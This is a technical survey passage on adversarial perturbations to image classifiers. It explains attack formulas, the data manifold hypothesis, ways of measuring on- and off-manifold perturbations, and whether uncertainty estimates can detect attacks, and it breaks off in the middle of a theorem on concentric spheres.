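# On-manifold and off-manifold adversarial perturbations, and whether uncertainty estimates flag them

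## Small perturbations, data manifolds and the case for using uncertainty

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of pixel brightnesses, each from 0 to 1, and returns a probability for each class, such as 0.93 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.01 for truck. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Neural networks classify ordinary test pictures very accurately, but a change too faint for a person to notice can make them fail. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such a change for every picture they tried. Their changes made AlexNet, a well-known network, classify a series of unrelated photographs as "ostrich". They named the altered pictures adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a classifier mislabels it while its true class stays the same.

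One proposal for catching adversarial examples is to measure the classifier's uncertainty about each picture and set aside those with high uncertainty. The reasoning is that adversarial examples supposedly lie in regions where there are no real pictures, and uncertainty should be high where there are no data.

### How an attacker finds the perturbation

Training a network means adjusting its weights $\theta$ until a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is small. The loss measures how badly the prediction for input $x$ fits the correct label $y$; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a constrained maximisation:

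$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$, the attack strength, is the maximum size of $\delta$ the attacker may use. A value of $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret without knowing the norm, the rule for measuring size. The $L_\infty$ norm is the biggest change to any single number in the image, and the $L_2$ norm is the straight-line length of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255 in $L_\infty$, so each number may change by at most about 3% of its range. If all 3,072 numbers in the image change by that much, the $L_2$ norm of the perturbation is about 1.74.

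The limit on $\varepsilon$ is meant to keep the true class fixed, but it does so only roughly. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could classify correctly.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest attack in common use. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it:

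$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each number in the image raises the loss. FGSM takes one step and moves every number by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. This works well because many small changes add up when they all raise the loss. Suppose a linear score adds up 3,072 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1. Moving every input by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6. If the signs of the changes were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.17.

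Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ limits each number's change from its original value to at most $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that an attacker who follows gradients is unlikely to do much better, but they tested only those few images and offered the wider claim as a conjecture.

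Both formulas need the gradient of the network under attack. An attack that uses this gradient directly is called a white-box attack. An attacker without access to it can build the perturbation on a substitute network and apply it to the target, which is called a transfer attack. Szegedy and colleagues had already found evidence of transfer on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits. They trained networks on separate halves of the training images. When the perturbations were scaled up somewhat, adversarial images built on a network from one half fooled a network from the other half 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

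Transfer attacks are still weaker, and a defence tested only against them can look far more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues give figures for a CIFAR-10 network that underwent adversarial training, which means training on examples generated by PGD. All the attacks below use an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Network supplying the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
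| FGSM | the target itself (white-box) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the target itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the target itself (white-box) | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | an independently trained copy (transfer) | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained only on clean images (transfer) | 86.0% |

Someone who ran only the attack in the last row would conclude that the network was nearly immune.

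Robust accuracy is measured as the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack. Strictly, it is the share for which no perturbation within $\varepsilon$ succeeds, but nobody can search the whole region. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that any measured value is therefore an upper bound, which a stronger attack could lower. The distinction hardly matters for networks without special training. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, for example, has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

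### The data manifold

A 32 by 32 colour image has three numbers per pixel, or 3,072 in all, so it is a single point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Almost no points in that space look like natural images. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone keeps choosing all the numbers at random and, for all practical purposes, never gets a natural image. But there are always small changes that turn one photograph of a cat into another, such as making the light warmer, moving the cat left or turning its head a little.

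The manifold hypothesis combines these two observations. It holds that real data lie on or near a smooth set, called the data manifold, that has a much lower dimension than the space around it. A curved sheet of paper is similarly two-dimensional, although the room it sits in has three dimensions. Moving along the manifold means varying a few quantities, such as lighting, position and pose, each of which changes many pixels at once.

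Most estimators of a data manifold's dimension measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a data point. Doubling the radius roughly doubles the count on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used an estimator of this kind in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They got 13 to 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10, depending on how many neighbours they counted, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 numbers each. When they tested the method on dog images generated from ten free numbers, the estimates settled around ten. Salvatore and colleagues estimated about 20 dimensions for images of a single CIFAR-10 class.

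The exact values are not very reliable. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to the same 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1. Seven of the estimates fell between 8 and 16, and the eighth was 85. But even 85 is much smaller than 784, the number of pixels in each image, and the argument about adversarial examples depends only on the order of magnitude.

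The shape of the manifold is less certain than its low dimension. Pope and colleagues themselves call the hypothesis controversial for natural images. The data may lie near a manifold rather than exactly on it. There may also be several manifolds. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reviews evidence that each class of images has its own, disconnected from the others and with its own dimension. The number of dimensions left over, called the codimension, matters most for an attacker. If cat photographs vary in 20 ways, 3,052 independent directions lead away from them.

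### Where the off-manifold explanation came from

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples form extremely rare "pockets" that are nonetheless everywhere, much as the rational numbers have probability zero among the reals but lie arbitrarily close to every real number. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes a classifier that fits this analogy. It sorts irrational numbers correctly by sign and gets every rational number wrong, so it would pass any random test but have an adversarial example next to every input. The analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange classifier.

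Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. When they moved an image along the FGSM direction, the model gave wrong answers over long unbroken stretches. Correct answers were rare and confined to a thin manifold around the data. They argued that adversarial examples arise because many small changes add up, as in the linear example above. Tanay and Griffin objected that the score from the original image also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of the perturbation's effect to that score stays the same. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, about fifty times as many inputs, the perturbations that fooled a linear classifier looked just as strong as before.

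Tanay and Griffin proposed boundary tilting as an explanation in place of linearity. A classifier divides the whole input space, most of which contains no data, and the data don't determine where the boundary should run in those empty regions. For example, suppose the two classes sit at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so that the data vary only along the first coordinate. The rule "positive if $x_1 + kx_2 > 0$" classifies every point correctly for any value of $k$. With $k = 0$, the boundary is at distance 1 from each class. With $k = 10$, it tilts to within $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, of each class, so a perturbation a tenth as long can cross it. No test set drawn from the data could reveal the difference. They show that nearly the same holds when the data vary slightly in the extra direction. If the variance in that direction is one millionth of the variance in the main direction, tilting the boundary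 from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the data.

In this toy model, the shortest path to an error leaves the manifold, and later authors adopted this view. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, already described it as widely accepted. They also found by measurement that ordinary attacks leave the manifold almost at right angles. Researchers continued to disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists half a dozen competing explanations, including that networks are too linear and that they are too nonlinear, and finds none of them both simple and testable.

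### From distance to uncertainty

If adversarial examples lie off the manifold, one could try to detect them by measuring their distance from it. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain that few people do this directly because pixel distance is a poor guide to how different two pictures look, and models of the probability of whole images are hard to scale up. They use the classifier's uncertainty as a substitute.

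Uncertainty comes in two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to settle what the model should predict at an input, so more training examples near that input would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data, because the classes overlap or the labels are noisy, as with a scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that should grow with distance from the data.

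An early experiment hinted that uncertainty could flag adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on a radial basis function network, a simple model that gives high probabilities only near stored points. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Such models do not generalise well, and in 2017 several groups looked for the same behaviour in stronger classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) put a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its training data, on top of a deep network. On adversarial inputs, the combined model often returned near-even probabilities, indicating high uncertainty. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017)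 reports that the uncertainty of an approximately Bayesian network rose on adversarial MNIST images, and interprets this as a sign that the images lie outside the training distribution.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) stated the assumption most openly in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They reasoned that moving along the manifold can change what a picture shows, but an adversarial perturbation makes no meaningful change, so it must push the picture off the manifold. This doesn't follow, because a short move along the manifold may also leave the true class unchanged. Their detector combined a measure of how densely training examples of the predicted class surround the input in the network's internal representation with a measure of how much the prediction varies when random units are switched off. Given one adversarial MNIST image and one normal or noisy image, it ranked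 the adversarial one as more suspicious 92.6% of the time. The attacks in that test targeted only the classifier, not the detector.

The idea is still in use. *USAD* (2026), a statistical detector, treats displacement off the clean data manifold as a well-established pattern and bases one of its two tests on it.

### The argument and its three premises

Put in order, the case for detection by uncertainty runs as follows.

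1. Adversarial inputs leave the data manifold.
2. Epistemic uncertainty rises off the manifold.
3. It rises within the small distance an attacker uses, and stays high when the attacker optimises against it.

Therefore a threshold on uncertainty flags adversarial inputs. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, give the simplest form of this rule, which accepts an input if its uncertainty is below the threshold $T$ and rejects it otherwise. They add that an attacker must then change the predicted class without changing the uncertainty. The rule also requires clean images to have low uncertainty, or it will reject them too.

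Each premise can fail while the others hold. Some adversarial inputs lie on the data manifold. Stutz and colleagues used a generative model to construct such inputs, which look like plausible images, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail. Even a perfect detector of off-manifold inputs would miss these. Malinin and Gales accept that no classifier can avoid them entirely, because any classifier that makes errors on natural images has some.

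Distance from the data does not guarantee uncertainty either. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to an ordinary MNIST network. It gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them, and its average confidence on those images was 92.8%. Bayesian methods aim to fix this fault, but Smith and Gal found that the low-compute approximation most detectors use still gives low uncertainty in some regions far from the data.

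Even if uncertainty rises off the manifold, it may rise too slowly. It could be very high on random noise and yet, at a distance of 8/255, which is all the attacker needs, be no higher than on clean photographs. Or it could be high at that distance for ordinary attacks but drop once the attacker optimises for low uncertainty as well. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes attacks on the uncertainty estimate of a small Bayesian network trained on MNIST. These attacks raised uncertainty on ordinary digits until it was nearly useless for telling digits from foreign characters. Lowering it on the foreign characters proved harder. An attacker has to lower uncertainty to stay below a threshold, so the experiment counts only partly against the third premise.

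## What it means to stay on the manifold or leave it

The first premise of the detection argument is that adversarial inputs leave the data manifold. Most perturbations move an input partly along the manifold and partly away from it, so testing the premise requires defining what counts as leaving. It also requires a description of the manifold, and nobody has an exact one for photographs.

### Splitting a perturbation in two

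Let $\mathcal M$ be a smooth manifold with $k$ dimensions inside an $n$-dimensional space, and let $x$ be a point on it. The tangent space at $x$ consists of the directions in which the manifold runs near that point, as *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (2017) defines it. For a curve it is the tangent line, and for a globe it is a flat sheet touching the surface at one spot. If the matrix $P_x$ projects vectors onto these directions, every perturbation splits into two parts:

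$$\delta = \underbrace{P_x\,\delta}_{\text{tangent part}} + \underbrace{(I - P_x)\,\delta}_{\text{normal part}}$$

"Normal" means perpendicular to the manifold, so the squared lengths of the tangent and normal parts add up to the squared length of $\delta$. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) calls a perturbation on-manifold if it has only a tangent part and off-manifold if it has only a normal part. Almost every real perturbation has both, so we have to state how large each part is.

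On a flat manifold, the tangent and normal components of a perturbation are enough to tell whether it leaves the manifold. A curved manifold bends away from its tangent directions, so a tangent step can leave it. On a circle of radius 1, a tangent step of length 0.1 ends only 0.005 outside the circle, but one of length 1 ends 0.41 outside. A purely normal step can also end on the manifold, since a step of length 2 straight inwards lands on the opposite side of the circle.

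How small a tangent step must be to end near the manifold depends on the manifold's reach, which is the largest distance $r$ such that every point closer than $r$ to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius. Two parallel sheets have a reach of half the gap between them, so a manifold can have a small reach because it bends sharply or because two pieces come close together. *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* (Arias-Castro and Chau, 2020) states the standard bound that a tangent step of length $s \le r/3$ ends within $s^2/r$ of the manifold. If the reach were 20, a tangent step of length 1.74, the $L_2$ length of a full-strength attack on CIFAR-10, would end within about 0.15 of the manifold. If the reach were 5, the same step would be longer than $r/3$ and the bound would not apply. Srinivas and colleagues expect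 image manifolds to be quite smooth, though this is not a measured result.

A larger perturbation is therefore on-manifold if its endpoint, $x + \delta$, lies on $\mathcal M$. Attacks that travel far along a manifold take a step and then return to it. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) does this with an estimated manifold for each class, and *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) does it with an exactly known sphere.

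### The true class must stay the same

Someone who moves far enough along the manifold of handwritten digits can turn a 5 into a 6. A classifier that then answers "6" has made no mistake. Stutz and colleagues therefore build the true class into their definition. Let $p$ be the data distribution and $f$ the classifier. A changed version $\tilde x$ of an image from class $y$ is an on-manifold adversarial example if $y$ is still its most probable class and the classifier nevertheless gives a different answer:

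$$p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x)\ \text{ for every other class } y', \quad\text{and yet}\quad f(\tilde x) \neq y.$$

Here $p(y \mid \tilde x)$ is the probability that an image exactly like $\tilde x$ belongs to class $y$. If 60% of the people who write a certain scrawl mean a 5 and 40% mean a 6, its true class is 5, and answering "6" counts as an error.

The condition excludes cases that a limit on the size of $\delta$ would let through. In *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele give a minimal example in which one class always sits at 0 and the other always at $\varepsilon$. An input moved from 0 to $\varepsilon$ now belongs to the second class, so the classifier should change its answer, even though this would count as a failure if only the size of the perturbation were limited. They raise the same objection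 to an argument by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness must conflict. The attack in that argument's toy dataset, with the values that Stutz and colleagues use for illustration, moves a point to where its original class has a probability of less than two in a billion.

The inequality doesn't restrict points to the manifold, so Stutz and colleagues add that requirement separately by considering only points with $p(\tilde x) > 0$. They need it because Bayes' rule computes $p(y \mid \tilde x)$ by dividing by $p(\tilde x)$, which gives zero divided by zero off the manifold. The definition therefore doesn't determine the true class of an off-manifold image, which has to be established some other way.

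Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, assume that human judgment provides an "oracle" boundary, which assigns a class to every possible input, including those no camera would produce. Srinivas and colleagues instead spread the data distribution out with noise so that it covers the whole space and probabilities are defined everywhere. The choice between these approaches hardly matters for a cat photograph with faint noise, since everyone still sees a cat.

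Papers define "on-manifold attack" differently. Haldar and colleagues use the term for perturbations along the data manifold that aim to change the label a person would tend to give, as well as the model's. Most of those are not adversarial examples under the definition of Stutz and colleagues. Success rates for "on-manifold attacks" in two papers can therefore measure different things.

### Getting hold of a manifold

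The cleanest solution is to create the dataset from scratch. Stutz and colleagues built a dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating each letter in a 28 by 28 image. Six continuous numbers control these changes, so the images of each letter in each typeface form a six-dimensional manifold in a 784-dimensional space. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated 60 by 60 images of curves for the task of deciding whether a curve crosses itself. Their program computes the correct answer from the curve's coordinates, so they could recompute the true class after every perturbation instead of assuming it had stayed the same.

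A known generator removes doubt about where the manifold is, but its images are artificial and far simpler than photographs. Finding the nearest point on the manifold still requires a numerical search. On FONTS, Stutz and colleagues ran 100 steps of gradient descent over the six numbers while holding the letter and typeface fixed. If another typeface had come closer to the perturbed image, their procedure would have overstated the image's distance from the manifold.

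For real images, the usual substitute is a learned generator. Stutz and colleagues trained one for each class. It has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. The attacker computes the code $z = \mathrm{enc}(x)$ and perturbs the code instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)),\, y\big)$$

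The loss gradient passes back through the classifier and then the decoder, so PGD works as usual. Every candidate is a decoder output, so it lies on the learned manifold. Stutz and colleagues used codes of ten numbers and set $\eta = 0.3$. Their attacks thickened strokes or altered details of a character, whereas ordinary attacks added what looked like random noise.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that a small change in the latent code can produce an image far from the original in pixel distance. Whether the perturbed image keeps its true label also depends on the decoder. Training one decoder per class is meant to keep the class fixed. When Stutz and colleagues trained a single decoder on all classes, some of their examples changed class even with $\eta$ reduced to 0.1.

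Better training cannot remove every fault of a decoder. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, consider data that fall into several separate pieces. A continuous decoder can stretch and bend the space of codes but cannot tear it into separate pieces. If the codes come from fewer Gaussians than the data have pieces, and the pieces are far enough apart relative to the noise, the decoder must produce some images in the gaps between them. Using one decoder per class avoids producing images between classes, but there may also be gaps within a class, such as those between typefaces.

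A method that needs less computation uses no generator. For EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, Stutz and colleagues found a test image's 50 nearest neighbours in the data and treated the flat space spanned by the vectors from the image to these neighbours as the manifold. Least squares then gives the closest point in that space. Because the neighbours are some distance from the image, the vectors cut across the manifold's curves. Fifty vectors may also be too many. Haldar and colleagues estimate about 13 to 15 dimensions for MNIST with two neighbour-based methods, and 38 with a third. A 50-dimensional space would then contain many directions that lead off the manifold, so measured distances to the manifold would be too small.

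Other flat approximations cover a whole class or dataset. *Persistent Classification* (2024) projects gradients onto a fixed set of component vectors, and Xiao and colleagues use the directions in which the training images of a class vary most. The smallest subspace in their CIFAR-10 experiments has 500 dimensions, while estimates of the data's dimension are around 30 or fewer, so "on-manifold" in those experiments means something closer to "in the directions of large variance".

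*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* uses a learned decoder to build a flat approximation of the manifold near an image $x$. The procedure encodes $x$ and decodes the result to get a reconstruction $x'$. It then nudges each number in the code slightly, decodes again, and records how the image changed. These changes span an approximate tangent space at $x'$, which stands in for the tangent space at $x$.

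That substitution is questionable because the average $L_2$ distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.76 on ImageNet, while the ordinary attacks in the same experiments had limits of 2, 0.5 and 2 respectively. On CIFAR-10, the original image was on average about sixteen times further from the learned manifold than the attack could move it. The paper also gives a mean squared error of 0.0001 for CIFAR-10, which does not match the distance of 7.88. Averaged over 3,072 numbers, that error would mean a distance of about 0.55, which is still larger than the attack limit. The method may still give roughly the right directions, but it cannot be used to determine whether a particular image lies on the manifold.

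Newer work has not solved the problem. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) must estimate the tangent space before measuring the tangent part of a perturbation. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) pulls attacks towards the manifold with an approximate projection, and notes that stronger generative models bring them closer but require more computation. *Hard-label Manifolds* (2021) uses the Fréchet Inception Distance instead of locating the manifold. This score compares two sets of images using a trained network's internal features.

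### How ordinary attacks leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues used two of these methods to measure how far PGD adversarial examples lie from the manifold. They attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset and stopped each attack as soon as the predicted class changed. The $L_\infty$ limit was 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Attacks on several trained networks gave 4,377 adversarial examples on FONTS and 3,837 on EMNIST. For each example, they found its projection $\pi(\tilde x)$, the closest point on the manifold, and measured the distance $\|\tilde x - \pi(\tilde x)\|_2$.

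On FONTS, the closest point was almost always the original test image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about the same as $\|\delta\|_2$, the length of the perturbation. This happens when a perturbation leaves the manifold at nearly a right angle, since a sizeable tangent part would have moved the closest point along the manifold. The result was the same on EMNIST with the 50-neighbour approximation, and 667 examples made by attacking the latent code lay clearly closer to the manifold than the PGD examples. The supplementary material repeats the EMNIST measurement with the neighbours centred on their own mean instead of on the test image, adds Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and tries a different attack. PGD examples stayed clearly separate from the test images, and the other attack's examples also seemed to leave the manifold.

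Stutz and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the loss gradient to point off the manifold. A well-trained classifier has a loss near zero on almost all real images, so the loss barely changes along the manifold. If it is constant there, its slope in every tangent direction is zero, and the whole gradient must be normal to the manifold. This argument holds only where the loss is flat along the manifold, which it isn't near the classifier's mistakes on real images. The argument also concerns the raw gradient, but FGSM and the usual $L_\infty$ version of PGD keep only the sign of each component. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* notes that this changes the direction.

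But a right angle to the manifold is less informative than it sounds, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is also nearly perpendicular to any low-dimensional surface. If the space has $n$ dimensions and the surface has $k$, the total length of a random perturbation is about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times the length of its tangent part. In Stutz and colleagues' EMNIST test, where $n = 784$ and $k = 50$, the normal part of a random perturbation would be about 97% as long as the whole. On FONTS, where $k = 6$, it would be more than 99% as long, so random noise would have produced nearly the same distances from the manifold in both tests.

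*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* makes this comparison directly. A higher ratio means a more nearly perpendicular perturbation.

| Dataset | Image dimensions $n$ | Manifold dimensions $k$ | Ratio for random noise | Ratio for PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7 | 3.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.89 | 5.59 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.48 | 5.5 |

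PGD perturbations were more perpendicular to the manifold than random noise only on CIFAR-10. On the other two datasets, they had a larger tangent component than random noise, but the normal component still caused nearly all of the change in the prediction.

The first premise therefore holds for the attacks people normally run, at least on these images, mostly because there are so many ways to leave the manifold. Stutz and colleagues used 28 by 28 greyscale images. In EMNIST, some background pixels never vary, so changing one by any amount takes the image off the manifold. There is no such easy test for photographs, and the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures depend on the rough decoder-based planes described above. None of the measurements rules out adversarial examples on the manifold, which Stutz and colleagues created deliberately.

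The distances don't provide a detector either, because the EMNIST calculation needs both the original image and the perturbed one, and a defender sees only the perturbed one. Since the original image lies on the manifold, the perturbed image is at most $\|\delta\|_2$ from the manifold, and any warning sign has to appear within that distance.

### Hard cases

Suppose an attacker slowly closes the lower loop of a 5 until most people would read a 6. The image stays on the manifold throughout, but the label condition fails once 6 becomes more probable than 5. The correct answer is then "6" rather than "5". Kindermans and Staats scored their classifiers this way and found that larger steps along their manifold changed the true class more often. An experimenter who kept the old labels would have counted many correct answers as successful attacks.

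Averaging the pixels of a 0 and a 1 gives a grey ring with a grey stroke through it. Nobody writes that, so the blend is off the manifold even though both digits are on it. A straight line between two points of a curved manifold generally leaves the manifold. For example, on the circle of radius 1, the midpoint between (1, 0) and (0, 1) lies 0.29 inside the circle. By contrast, a hurried scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 is on the manifold, because people do write such scrawls, and the uncertainty about its class is aleatoric. If the two readings are exactly equally likely, no single class is the most probable, so the image cannot be an adversarial example for either.

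Harmless sensor noise is harder to classify as on or off the manifold. If a camera adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a length of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.55$. If the manifold is 20-dimensional, the part of the noise perpendicular to it has more than 99% of that length. The noise therefore moves the image slightly further off the manifold than an attacker with an $L_2$ limit of 0.5 could, usually without changing anything that matters. But real cameras add noise, so one could equally count noisy photographs as part of the data. Jang and colleagues model an observed image as a point on the manifold plus a random noise vector. The data then have some density around the manifold, so there is no sharp boundary between on and off unless one chooses a density threshold. Kindermans and Staats mention lens distortions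 and compression artefacts as reasons why the question is difficult for natural images.

An imperfect generator can produce an image that is on the learned manifold but off the true one. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this and show an irregular "A" as an example. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, most of their on-manifold examples were not very realistic. A classifier that fails on a distorted face may therefore be failing off the true manifold, even if the attack is called on-manifold.

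Rare images are still on the manifold. FONTS rotates letters by up to 90 degrees in either direction, with every angle equally likely. If Stutz and colleagues had instead drawn the angles from a bell curve around zero, sideways letters would have been very rare but still possible. A misread sideways letter would therefore still meet the definition, just as a misread upright one does.

### Off the manifold, low density and far from the training data

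Arguments about uncertainty often treat being off the manifold and having low density as the same thing. An input is off the manifold if the data distribution could not have produced it, and has low density if the distribution could produce it but seldom does. A third idea, being far from the training data, depends on which examples are in the training set and how distance is measured.

A toy model shows how much they can differ. The manifold is a circle of radius 1. The upper half receives 99% of the data, spread evenly, and the lower half receives 1%. The training set has 100 points, with 99 evenly spaced on the upper half and one at the bottom. A distribution confined to a curve has no ordinary density in the plane, so the toy model adds Gaussian noise, as in the model of Jang and colleagues, here with a standard deviation of 0.05.

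| Point | Distance from the circle | Density with noise | Distance to nearest training point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the circle, (0, 1) | 0 | 2.5 | at most 0.02 |
| Just above the top, (0, 1.05) | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Lower left, (−0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 0.025 | 0.77 |

Only the point just above the top is off the manifold. Yet its density is 60 times higher than that of the lower-left point, and it is about fifteen times closer to the training data. A method that measures density or distance to the training data would flag the lower-left point instead.

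Whether an image is on the manifold also depends on how the manifold is defined. Malinin and Gales use a single manifold for all natural images. A photograph from CIFAR-100, whose classes do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10, lies on that manifold but outside the training distribution of a CIFAR-10 classifier. If the manifold is instead defined by the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the same photograph is off-manifold. Such a photograph is outside the training distribution without any adversarial perturbation, so a detector that flags photographs like it may still miss attacked ones.

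In high dimensions, even ordinary new images are far from the training data, although they lie on the manifold. According to Arias-Castro and Chau, if $N$ points are drawn evenly from a $k$-dimensional manifold, the largest distance from any point on the manifold to its nearest sample is of the order of $(\log N / N)^{1/k}$. With 50,000 points, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, that is about 0.0002 for a curve and about 0.66 for a 20-dimensional manifold. Halving the distance in 20 dimensions would take roughly a million times as many images.

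Epistemic uncertainty depends on how much data lies near the input, but Stutz and colleagues' measurements show only that PGD examples are off the manifold. An attacked image is at most $\|\delta\|_2$ further from the nearest training example than the clean image was, and the clean image may already have been far from any training example.

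## Classifier errors on the manifold

Ordinary attacks usually leave the data manifold, but classifiers also make errors on it, including every mistake on an ordinary test photograph. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the sea and so may fail on a picture of a shark lying on sand. It is less obvious whether on-manifold errors lie close to correctly classified inputs, where an attacker could reach them with a small change.

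### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied errors on the manifold with an artificial dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a later version of *Adversarial Spheres*. The dataset consists of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each data point comes from either sphere with equal probability and is uniformly distributed over its surface, and the classifier has to decide which sphere it came from. The two surfaces are the manifold, and a point's distance from the centre determines its true class.

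They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. It made no errors. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that stays on the sphere. If $g^t$ is the direction in which the loss rises, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \|x^0\|_2\,\frac{x^t + \alpha g^t}{\|x^t + \alpha g^t\|_2}.$$

The division rescales the point to its original length, which puts it back on its own sphere. The true class therefore cannot change.

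The nearest error this attack found was, on average, 0.18 from its random starting point on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. The errors occupy a tiny part of the sphere. On a random two-dimensional slice through the centre, the network's boundary was almost a perfect circle midway between the two classes, but on a slice through two directions found by the attack, the network assigned the whole outer circle to the inner sphere.

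These errors are on the manifold and have the same density as every other point on their sphere, so a detector that measures density or distance to the manifold cannot catch them. Gilmer and colleagues argue that most of a classifier's errors on the sphere lie close to some correctly classified point, so adversarial errors are no different from the rest and nothing identifies them as the result of tampering. But this doesn't rule out telling errors from correct answers, which is what an uncertainty estimate is supposed to do.

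### Why rare errors are close to most points

Let $E$ be the part of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, $\mu(E)$ its share of the sphere, and $d(E)$ the mean distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest point of $E$. Theorem 5.1 of Gilmer and colleagues states that any classifier with accuracy $p = 1 - \mu(E)$ of at least one half (but less than 1) on the inner sphere satisfies

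$$d(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

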